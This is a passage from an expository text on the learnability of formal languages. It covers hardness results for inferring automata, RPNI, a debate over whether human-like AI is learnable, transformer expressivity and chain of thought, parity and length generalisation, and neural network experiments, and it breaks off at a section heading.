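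An automaton with three states fits: an accepting start state, a state Red that the symbols 1 and 3 lead to, and a state Blue that 2 leads to. From Red, p goes back to the start and q stays in Red. From Blue, q goes back to the start and p stays in Blue.

If we add a line r between 1 and 3, with 1r accepted and 3r rejected, the symbols 1 and 3 must lead to different states, because r has to lead to acceptance after 1 and rejection after 3. The automaton then needs a fourth state, just as the triangle needs a third colour.

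In general, K colours are enough exactly when some automaton with K + 1 states fits the labels. A fast method for finding the smallest automaton would therefore also give a fast method for colouring graphs.

The difficulty comes from gaps in the data. The sample has no label for 3p, for example, so the learner has to work out which points can share a state. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin gave an algorithm in 1973 that finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time if the sample labels every string up to a sufficient length. But such a sample can be very large, since there are over two million binary strings of up to 20 symbols.

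### Approximate answers and single runs

Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that letting a learner settle for a somewhat larger automaton than necessary doesn't help in the worst case. If the smallest consistent automaton has m states, then for any constant c, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one with at most mᶜ states, unless P = NP. In 2014 Chalermsook and colleagues showed that no efficient method can guarantee an automaton much smaller than a tree that only memorises the sample.

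In these proofs, the data can consist of many separate strings. Dumitru and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-complete when the data come from a single run of a machine without a reset. In such a run, an observer types one long binary string and records the light after every symbol, so the data are the labels of all the string's prefixes.

The construction encodes the points and lines of a graph in binary. A run of L zeros separates the code for a point from the code for a line, and the light changes only at the last zero. The automaton therefore has to count the zeros, which takes a chain of about L states. Two points can share a chain only if they can share a colour, so the number of chains depends on the number of colours. A much longer run of zeros precedes each piece. The limit on the number of states leaves room for only one chain of that length, so the automaton has to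 return to the same state after each long run.

Dumitru and colleagues also extended the barrier to approximation to data from several complete runs. They left the single-run case open because the resetting chain is so long that even a wasteful colouring gives an automaton less than twice the smallest possible size.

### Learners that can use any predictor

The results so far apply only to learners that produce an automaton. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that, if certain cryptographic systems are secure, no learner can predict the labels efficiently, even if it uses a neural network or any other program instead.

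In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a number with a public key, but decrypting it takes a secret key. In a toy version, the sender cubes the number and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The number 8 becomes 17, because 8³ = 512 = 15 × 33 + 17, and 5 becomes 26.

Suppose we label each encrypted number by whether the original was even or odd, so the encrypted number 17 can be labeled "even" and 26 "odd". Anyone can make as many examples as they like by choosing numbers and encrypting them. If an efficient learner could use these examples to predict the labels of new encrypted numbers noticeably better than guessing, its predictions would reveal the last binary digit of secret messages. Cryptographers have shown that, with real keys, this would be enough to recover the whole message.

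The argument applies to finite automata only if a reasonably small automaton can compute the label. Kearns and Valiant arranged the input so that an automaton with the secret key built into its transitions can do this. The input includes certain precomputed powers of the encrypted number and repeats everything many times so that the automaton can in effect reread it.

According to *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025), the result holds even for automata that accept only strings of one fixed length. Predicting their answers even slightly better than chance is as hard as breaking RSA. These languages are finite, so the difficulty appears at the bottom of the Chomsky hierarchy. A lack of data doesn't cause it, since the calculation with 1.5 million examples also applies to these automata.

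### Where queries help and where they don't

Membership queries remove this barrier for deterministic automata. L* can query strings that correct encryption would never produce, such as inputs whose copies should be identical but differ, and the answers reveal the automaton's states.

But queries don't help with every way of describing a regular language. In 1995 Angluin and Kharitonov proved, under similar cryptographic assumptions, that nondeterministic finite automata are hard to learn from random examples even with membership queries. Deterministic automata recognise the same languages but may need far more states. For example, a nondeterministic automaton with 21 states can recognise the binary strings whose 20th symbol from the end is a 1, by guessing which symbol that is. A deterministic one has to remember the last 20 symbols, which takes 1,048,576 states. L* is polynomial in the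 larger number. (The result also covers context-free grammars, because a nondeterministic automaton converts directly into a grammar of about the same size.)

Regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, are a third way to describe regular languages. They combine symbols using "or", concatenation and repetition. Converting an automaton into an expression, or the other way round, can make the description exponentially longer, so a proof that automata are hard to learn doesn't show that expressions are. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) proves that short expressions are hard to learn too.

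One of their proofs starts from logical formulas that join several lists of conditions with "or". For example, the formula "the first bit is 1 and the third is 0, or the second and third are both 1" becomes the expression 1(0|1)0 | (0|1)11, which is hardly longer. An algorithm that learns short expressions efficiently could therefore also learn these formulas efficiently, a task that other researchers had shown to be hard under standard assumptions.

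The table shows Attias and colleagues' results on learning from random examples. "Uniform" means all binary strings of a given length are equally likely. The results marked "hard" depend on unproven assumptions, only some of which are about cryptography.

| Short description | Examples only, any distribution | Examples only, uniform | With membership queries, any distribution | With membership queries, uniform |
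|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | Hard | Hard | Efficient | Efficient |
| Nondeterministic automaton | Hard | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Regular expression | Hard | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Regular expression with "and" or "not" | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

### Labels for the next symbol

More detailed labels can also help. In the setting that Bhattamishra and colleagues study, the learner sees only strings in the language, but every prefix comes with labels that show whether it is itself in the language and which symbols could come next. These labels make identification in the limit possible from positive examples, and sometimes they make learning very fast. If the language consists of all strings of length N with a 1 in the second place and a 0 in the fourth, a single example is enough, because the labels show where only one symbol is allowed.

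In general, though, the labels don't remove the computational barrier. Bhattamishra and colleagues construct a new language from any language A of binary strings of length N. The new language contains every binary string of length N followed by a 1, and contains such a string followed by a 0 only if the string is in A.

For N = 3, the learner might see 0101. After ε, 0 and 01, either symbol can follow, whatever A is. After 010, a 1 can follow, and a 0 can follow only if 010 is in A. So of all the labels, just one contains any information about A, and it is the ordinary label of 010. An efficient learner in this setting would therefore also be an efficient learner from ordinary labels, which Kearns and Valiant's result rules out. The same holds for neural networks trained to match such labels. (The same three researchers had argued the opposite in a 2023 workshop paper, and the new paper withdraws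 that claim.)

### Algorithms that merge states

All these results are about the worst case, and the data often make the problem much easier. RPNI, which Oncina and García published in 1992, builds the tree for the accepted strings and tries to merge its states in a fixed order. It undoes a merge if the resulting automaton accepts a rejected string.

Suppose the target is the language of strings with an even number of 1s, and the sample accepts ε, 0, 11 and 101 and rejects 1. The tree has six states, named after the strings that lead to them: ε, 0, 1, 10, 11 and 101.

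1. RPNI merges 0 with ε, which causes no conflict.
2. It tries to merge 1 with ε. The automaton would then accept 1, so 1 stays a separate state.
3. It tries to merge 10 with ε. Then 101 and 1 would have to lead to the same state, but the sample accepts one and rejects the other. It merges 10 with 1 instead, which also merges 101 with 11.
4. It merges 11 with ε.

The result is the correct two-state automaton, and further correct examples would not change it. Without 101 in the sample, RPNI would have no example of a 0 after an odd number of 1s, and its automaton would lack that transition.

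Every regular language has a characteristic set like this, whose size is polynomial in the number of states. If the data include it, RPNI finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the samples in those proofs leave out decisive strings. But a learner that doesn't know the target usually can't tell whether its sample includes a characteristic set.

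*Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) adapted the method to machines that write an output symbol in each state. Its algorithm finds the right machine from a characteristic set. An older algorithm for a more general class of transducers usually fails to find it from the same data, so a larger hypothesis class can make the learner worse.

Random automata tend to be easy to infer. Two states of a random automaton usually give different answers on about half of all continuations, so they agree on all of ten random continuations only about one time in a thousand. A random sample is therefore likely to contain strings that separate them. The lock that opens on one string of 40 symbols is hard to infer from a random sample, because almost every continuation gives the same answer from every state.

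The Abbadingo One competition of 1997 tested this on randomly drawn automata with roughly 64 to 512 states. Entrants received labelled binary strings and had to label new ones with at least 99% accuracy. One of the two winners, Rodney Price, used a state-merging algorithm that tries the merges with the most evidence first. It did better in practice than RPNI, although Giantamidis and Tripakis note that, unlike RPNI, it doesn't guarantee identification in the limit. Some of the problems with the least data remained unsolved.

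### An argument that human-like AI is unlearnable

The gap between the worst case and the actual case matters for a much broader claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from examples. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data, in which situations are paired with what people do in them, and who may use any learning method. The engineer only has to find, with some reasonable probability, a program of limited size that picks a human response slightly more often than chance, by a margin of at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the length of the situation's description.

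The argument has three premises:

1. Building human-like AI by machine learning requires an efficient method for this task.
2. Such a method would also efficiently solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, as Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, we draw labelled examples from a source. We know that either a small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and we have to find out which. With the engineer's method, we could train a program on the examples and test it on new ones. If it beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist.

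In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the argument uses two different sources of data. In the first premise, the examples come from human behaviour. The second premise works only if the method also succeeds on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules. The proof shows that no efficient method learns from every source, which researchers already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the sources on which every method fails.

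Guerzhoy also replaces "human-like AI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof works in the same way, although neural networks learned this task in 2012. This seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy claims only to have shown that the proof doesn't settle the question, not that human-like AI is learnable.

One way to repair the argument would be to find a hard problem inside human behaviour. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, perhaps even ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that including the written working in the data might make learning easier. Leaving it out might make the problem unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret pad that the learner never sees. The low standard of success is another obstacle, because a program could guess blindly whenever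 someone uses a cipher and still beat chance overall by getting ordinary situations right.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, their appearance on Earth would be exponentially unlikely, unless P = NP. This argument is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of behaviour, and evolution didn't have to work that way.

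Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated that existing systems would look like counterexamples, and reply that these systems seem human-like only in easy tests and are wrong in exponentially many situations. But a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly all the time. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely situations, a program that is right in 99% of them is wrong in about 10²⁸ of them.

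A later review by van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, restates the theorem without answering Guerzhoy. It adds that AI systems may predict human performance on well-defined tasks, and that the theorem rules out only predicting it across all domains. This would allow for success on ImageNet, but the proof does not distinguish general abilities from narrow ones. The situations in its reduction are arbitrary binary strings, and each behaviour is a single bit.

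## What neural networks can represent and what training reaches

Van Rooij and colleagues' imaginary engineer could use any learning method. In practice, the method is usually a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples. A network can fail because no setting of its weights gives the right answer at every input length, or because such a setting exists but training doesn't find it. Theorems about expressivity concern only the first kind of failure.

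### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers

When a simple recurrent network (RNN) reads the symbol xₜ, it updates its internal state h, a list of numbers, by computing

hₜ = tanh(A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ),

where the matrices A and B contain the weights, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. To use such a network as a recogniser, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, convert the last state into a probability and accept the string if it is at least one half.

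A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with extra memory cells. At each step, a cell's content c becomes f · c + i · g, where g is the proposed new content. The "gates" f and i, numbers between 0 and 1, set how much of the old content to keep and how much of the new to add. With f near 1, a cell can keep information over many steps.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no running state. It turns each symbol into a vector, often with information about its position, and passes all the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a weighted average of the vectors for each position, in which position j has score sⱼ and weight exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ). A small network then processes each position separately. In models that generate text, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

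Gradient training starts from random weights. It measures the network's errors on some examples with a loss, such as −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right label. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Butoi and colleagues point out that a label of "accept" or "reject" gives only one bit per string. In a recurrent network, the correction also has to pass back from the last symbol to the first, and it may shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large on the way. Many researchers therefore also train networks to predict which symbols could come next.

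### What recurrent networks can represent

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. Their proof needs numbers of unlimited precision and a network that can keep running after it has read the input.

A neural network can store a whole stack in one number by writing each 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the base-4 digit 3. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To remove the 1, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 1/4, the code for a stack that holds only 0. To add a symbol, it divides by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. Two stacks can serve as a tape, one for each side of the head.

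Each stored symbol takes two binary digits, so a 32-digit binary number can hold only 16 symbols. A network with limited precision is therefore only a finite automaton.

LSTMs can also count, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed in another 2018 paper. If both gates are at 1, a cell's value can go up or down by 1 at each symbol, like the counter that recognises aⁿbⁿ. In a simple RNN, tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1, so larger counts would have to lie closer and closer together. In the common 32-bit format for fractional numbers, the LSTM's counter works only up to 16,777,216, after which adding 1 changes nothing. But like the 32-bit counter in the earlier example, it follows a rule that would keep working with more memory.

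### Transformers as shallow circuits

A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) argues that this makes circuits a better standard for measuring transformers than the Chomsky hierarchy, which suits machines that update a state step by step.

A circuit consists of gates that compute simple functions such as "and", "or" and "not". Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, so a shallow circuit can finish quickly if all its gates work in parallel. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, and a language needs a family of circuits, one for each length, which a simple program must be able to construct. Three classes matter here, all with a number of gates polynomial in the input length n:

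- AC⁰ circuits have constant depth, and their "and" and "or" gates can have any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ circuits, or constant-depth threshold circuits, also have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ circuits have depth proportional to log n, and each gate has at most two inputs.

Every AC⁰ language is in TC⁰, and every TC⁰ language is in NC¹.

Transformers that write no intermediate output recognise only languages in TC⁰ if their numbers have about log n bits for an input of n symbols, or 20 bits for a million symbols. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit. Attention is the part that needs majority gates, because it averages over n numbers. If the number of bits stays fixed as inputs grow, the transformer recognises only languages in AC⁰.

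These classes cut across the Chomsky hierarchy:

| Language | Level | Smallest of the three classes known to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | Context-free | AC⁰ |
| ww, any string followed by its copy | Context-sensitive | AC⁰ |
| Strings with an even number of 1s (parity) | Regular | TC⁰ |
| Cup moves that restore the original order | Regular | NC¹ |

The copy language is easy for a circuit because each circuit is built for a single input length. The circuit for strings of 100 symbols compares the 1st symbol with the 51st, the 2nd with the 52nd and so on, all at once, and a single AND gate combines the results.

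Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity. Constant-depth circuits that also have majority gates can. A majority gate with some inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can test whether there are at least k ones. There are exactly k ones if there are at least k but not at least k + 1, and an "or" gate can combine the results for k = 0, 2, 4 and so on to test whether the number of ones is even.

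The last language describes moves on five numbered cups in a row. Each move either swaps the first two cups or moves the last cup to the front, and the language contains every sequence of moves that puts the cups back in their original order. A finite automaton needs only 120 states, one for each order of the cups. The order of the moves matters, whereas parity depends only on the number of 1s. A circuit can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 moves. The number of rounds grows with log n for n moves, while a transformer's number of layers stays fixed.

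*M²RNN* (2026) describes the general form of this problem, which covers all rearrangements of five objects, as NC¹-complete. If TC⁰ contained it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt this, but when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, nobody had proved even that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. So the claim that transformers can't represent every regular language rests on a widely accepted but unproven assumption.

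### Writing intermediate tokens

A language model can write intermediate text before its answer, which is called chain of thought. It writes one token (a symbol or short piece of text) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. This text gives the transformer a memory, and each token it writes adds another pass through its layers.

The transformer can write the current order of the cups after each move. Each step then depends only on the last order and the next move, so n tokens are enough for n moves.

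The same approach works for a Turing machine. At each step, the transformer outputs the machine's new state, the symbol the machine writes on the tape and the direction it moves. The transformer doesn't write out the tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head. It adds up all the moves so far to find the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. For example, on the input ab, the bracket machine from the section on traces first replaces the a with x and moves right, then replaces the b with x and moves left. The two moves cancel, so the head is back on the first square, where the machine last wrote x.

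In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how the number of tokens affects what a transformer can recognise. The table combines their results with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect. It assumes about log n bits of precision, and some results use an idealised form of attention that averages only the highest-scoring positions.

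| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Languages the transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only languages in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, but only context-sensitive ones |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the languages in P |
| Unlimited | All recursively enumerable languages |

With a linear number of tokens, the transformer has about as much memory as a linear bounded automaton, which explains the limit in the second row. P, in the third row, includes every context-free language but probably not the context-sensitive languages that are PSPACE-complete.

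In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using circuits. A transformer can write the value of one gate per token, so T tokens are enough to evaluate a circuit with T gates, however deep it is. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer probably takes too much computation to be practical. All these theorems assume weights chosen for the purpose, so they don't show that training would produce such weights.

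### State-space, linear recurrent and looped models

Ordinary recurrent networks can track the cups easily, since they update their state after each move. But they have to process a long text one step at a time, which makes training slow. Linear recurrent networks are a compromise. Their state S changes by

Sₜ = Aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where Aₜ and bₜ can depend on the current symbol. Two such updates in a row amount to one update of the same form, so a computer can combine them in pairs, as with the cup moves.

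What these networks can represent depends on the matrices Aₜ. In Mamba, a state-space model (an early kind of linear recurrent network), Aₜ is diagonal, so each number in the state gets its own multiplier. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, so they are poorly suited to tracking the cups, where the order of moves matters. Like transformers, these models stay within TC⁰. A matrix that moves numbers between positions in the state can represent a cup move directly.

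In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the newer designs. They found that DeltaNet and RWKV-7, whose matrices are diagonal apart from a simple correction, can solve NC¹-complete problems and somewhat more, yet are almost as easy to run in parallel as transformers. Nonlinear recurrent networks with about log n bits of precision can solve problems as hard as any that a Turing machine can solve with log n cells of working memory, but they probably require circuits of depth around (log n)². For inputs between 64,000 and a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20 and (log n)² is 256 to 400.

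Small design choices can determine whether a network can represent parity. In DeltaNet, the state is multiplied by 1 − β along one direction (if the vector for that direction has length 1). If β must lie between 0 and 1, this multiplier is always positive, and a fixed-precision DeltaNet can't recognise parity. Allowing β to go up to 2 lets the multiplier be negative, so each 1 in the input can flip the state's sign along that direction.

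The drawback of linear recurrent networks is their limited memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out that they have trouble recalling many details of the input because their state has a fixed size. A transformer, by contrast, can look back at any earlier symbol.

Looped transformers run the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. A fixed number of loops doesn't help with inputs of unlimited length. But if the number of loops can grow with log n, each loop can combine neighbouring blocks of cup moves, and the model can solve the problem.

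### Why transformers have trouble learning parity

The parity circuit above suggests that a transformer with enough precision should be able to recognise parity, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built one by hand. When they used gradient training, it did not produce such a solution. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and still get it right on longer strings, as the experiments in the next section confirm.

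Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the problem to sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs of a given length. For strings of 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101, because flipping any bit changes the output. The average is about 8 for "more 1s than 0s", where flipping one bit can change the output only when the counts of 1s and 0s differ by one, and it is 1 for "the first bit is 1".

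Attention takes averages, so in a long input each bit usually has only a small effect. A transformer can magnify small differences through layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by its spread, when that spread is tiny. Hahn and Rofin prove that for a transformer to compute parity, its weights or this magnification must grow with the input length.

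But this magnifies errors too. Suppose a slightly wrong weight shifts a transformer's estimate of the share of 1s in a string by 0.1 percentage points. In a 100-bit string, one bit changes the share by a whole percentage point, so the error is harmless. In a 10,000-bit string, the same error amounts to ten bits, so the estimate can no longer be used to determine parity.

Their main theorem makes this precise for transformers in general. If a transformer computes parity with outputs 1 and −1, even a tiny random change to its weights raises its average squared error to nearly 1 or more on long enough inputs. A network that always output 0 would have an error of exactly 1. Weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, surrounded by settings that fail on long strings. A network whose training ends very near one of these settings may do well at the lengths it was trained on, but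 its remaining error will show on longer strings.

Hahn and Rofin tested this on transformers trained with inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Random changes to the weights did more damage to the transformers trained on parity as the inputs got longer. The changes did far less damage to those trained on the less sensitive functions, and input length made little difference.

Intermediate tokens remove the difficulty of learning parity. If the transformer writes the parity of the bits so far after reading each bit, each new token depends only on the previous parity and the next bit, so each step has low sensitivity however long the string is. Expressivity alone doesn't explain this benefit, since a transformer can represent parity without intermediate tokens.

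The theorem describes which solutions are fragile but not how training proceeds. It covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, which excludes the kind that generates text, and it applies in the limit of very long inputs. Still, it explains a failure that the circuit classes do not.

A lack of examples doesn't seem to explain the transformer's difficulty with parity. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a mixture of an easy language and parity, and controlled exactly how often the parity part occurred. As it became more frequent, the transformer's error on it levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

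### Predicting length generalisation from short programs

Length generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. Several researchers have proposed that transformers achieve it on tasks that can be solved by a short program in a language suited to their architecture. The most developed version of this proposal uses a small programming language called C-RASP. At each position in the input, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not".

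For example, this program recognises aⁿbⁿ:

1. Mark every a that has at least one b before it.
2. Accept if there are no marks, there is at least one a, and there are as many a's as b's.

It works for every n, and a similar program recognises aⁿbⁿcⁿ. No C-RASP program recognises parity. C-RASP can count the 1s, but a fixed set of comparisons changes its answer only a few times as the count rises, while parity changes with every additional 1. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that C-RASP still can't recognise parity when given some information about positions. C-RASP can therefore recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive, but not parity, a regular language that needs only two states.

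(C-RASP is exactly as expressive as a kind of transformer with fixed precision outside attention, so a transformer of that kind can't represent parity at all. Whether "a transformer can represent parity" is true depends on the details of the idealised transformer, including its precision and its layer normalisation.)

Huang and colleagues also prove that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs if the target has a C-RASP program. For each n, this learner picks a transformer that fits the target on all strings of up to n/2 symbols and is nearly as simple as possible, by measures such as the number of layers and the size of the weights. From some n onwards, its choice is right on all strings of up to n symbols. The proof resembles identification by enumeration, in that the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms and longer strings eventually rule out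 all the wrong ones. As with Gold's learners, the theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens.

The theory also predicts the results of real training fairly well. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, with a similar guarantee when the alphabet grows with the inputs.

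### How long and how many the examples must be

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can, in general, calculate from the size of the target's C-RASP program how long the training strings have to be, even if counts are nested only two deep. A C-RASP program can check whether the numbers of different symbols in a string solve a system of whole-number equations. It accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution, and no algorithm can decide in general whether they have one. If we could calculate a sufficient length, we could decide this by running the program on all strings up to that length.

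For transformers with fixed precision throughout, the calculation is possible. Strings of length exponential in the program's size are enough, and in the worst case at least one string that long is necessary.

In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a related bound to address an apparent counterexample, the set of strings with an even number of a's and at most 2k of them. This capped version of parity has a C-RASP program, which accepts if the number of a's is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 2k. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise, but in experiments they fail even for k = 50.

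Zetzsche and colleagues point to the length of this program, which grows in proportion to k. They prove that the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the program's size, improving on an earlier doubly exponential bound. The proof compresses repetitive strings, so that a thousand a's in a row become "a, 1,000 times". Any two different programs of limited size disagree on some string with a short compressed form, and there are only exponentially many short forms. For capped parity, this gives a bound exponential in k. For the language "more than k a's", the program only has to contain the number k, which takes about log k symbols, so the bound is polynomial in k. Transformers generalise well on that language.

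This fits the experiments but doesn't fully explain them. The bound only gives a number of examples that is enough, so capped parity might still be learnable from far fewer. The sensitivity account suggests another reason for the failure, since capped parity is the same as ordinary parity on short strings with at most 2k a's.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the number and length of the examples together. They study fixed-precision transformers without positional information, which behave like finite automata that never return to a state once they have left it. Parity is outside this class because its two-state automaton keeps returning to states it has left. Their idealised learner tries random weights until some setting fits all the examples, so it is more likely to find functions that many settings produce.

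Take an automaton that tracks where the learner's transformer and the target disagree, and let C be an upper limit on how many times it can change state. If the two agree on all strings of up to C symbols, they agree on every string. With N random examples of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

1 / (N · a(K)),

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. This is a lower limit on the chance that a string of K symbols takes the automaton to a state it can't leave.

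Suppose C = 15 and the alphabet is binary. For K = 15, all 15 trials must succeed, so a(K) is 1/32,768. For K = 30, a(K) is about 0.57, so doubling the length of the examples cuts the number of examples the bound requires by a factor of nearly 19,000. Doubling the length again cuts the number by less than half, because a(K) can't exceed 1, so from K = 30 on, adding examples is more useful than lengthening them.

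## Experiments that train neural networks on tasks from each level

Most theorems on length generalisation are about idealised learners, so experiments are needed to find out what ordinary training achieves. Delétang and colleagues introduced the design that later experiments followed. To test whether a task's level predicts which networks can learn it, they trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from the regular, context-free and context-sensitive levels. They trained the networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs more than ten times as long.

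### Training on 40 symbols and testing on 500

Each network trained on a million batches of 128 freshly generated inputs, each 1 to 40 symbols long, and was tested on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. A network's score is the share of output symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths. Delétang and colleagues counted a score of 90% as success. For each task and type of network, they report only the best run in their main results, chosen from ten random starting points and several other settings.

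The experiments compared a simple RNN, an LSTM and a transformer with two recurrent networks that have an external memory. One of these, the Stack-RNN, can push a value onto a stack, pop the top value or leave the stack unchanged. The network gives each action a share, and the new stack is the average of the three possible results, weighted by those shares. It can't pick a single action because gradient training works only if small changes in the network's weights cause small changes in the error.

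Suppose each stack cell holds one number (the experiments use eight), with 1 in the top cell and 0 in the cell below it. The network gives a share of 0.9 to pushing 0 and 0.1 to leaving the stack unchanged. The top cell becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the next cell becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The result is close to a real push, but such small errors can add up over a long input.

The Tape-RNN blends five actions in the same way. It can write a value and then stay, move left or move right, or it can jump left or right without writing. Each jump covers as many cells as the input has symbols. In some runs the network also gets extra steps to use the tape before producing its output. Delétang and colleagues enlarged both the stack and the tape for the longer test inputs so that neither ran out of space.

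The table shows the best scores on five of the tasks, in percent. Guessing gives about 50%, or 20% for sorting, which uses five symbols.

| Task | Level | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicating a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
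| Binary multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sorting (bucket sort) | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The RNN succeeded only on the four regular tasks. The Stack-RNN succeeded on those and on three of the four context-free tasks. The Tape-RNN succeeded on all of these and on four of the seven context-sensitive tasks. The transformer didn't fit this pattern, succeeding only on sorting and on checking whether a string's first and last symbols are equal.

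The scores count correct symbols rather than whole answers. A network that wrote the first 40 symbols of every reversed string correctly and guessed the rest would score about 61%, close to the scores of the RNN, the LSTM and the transformer. A network that got each symbol right with probability 0.99 would score 99%, but it would write fewer than 1% of the 500-symbol strings without a mistake.

### What the trained networks do with their memory

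A high score on longer inputs is good evidence that a network has found the right method. Delétang and colleagues looked for further evidence in the internal workings of some of the networks. When they plotted the RNN's internal states on the parity task, the states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read. Two states are enough to compute parity, but four still make a finite automaton. The Stack-RNN never pushed anything onto its stack during this task.

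To reverse a string, the Stack-RNN pushed each symbol until the input ended and then popped them one by one. In arithmetic with brackets, it pushed the result so far at each opening bracket and popped it at the closing one. Both are textbook methods for a pushdown automaton. The Tape-RNN's behaviour was harder to interpret, but on the duplication task it clearly wrote the input to the tape, made a second copy and then read both out.

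The transformer partly succeeded at tracking moves around a cycle of five positions, scoring 61.9% where guessing gives 20%, because its first layer spread attention evenly over the moves. This gives the proportion of each kind of move instead of the number. Each move changes these proportions less in a longer sequence, so the five possible answers get closer together until the network can no longer separate them.

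The length of the training strings also matters. Stack-RNNs trained to reverse strings of fewer than ten symbols failed on longer ones, probably because memorising was enough to fit the training strings. When trained on longer strings, they learned the general method.

### The best run and the settings behind it

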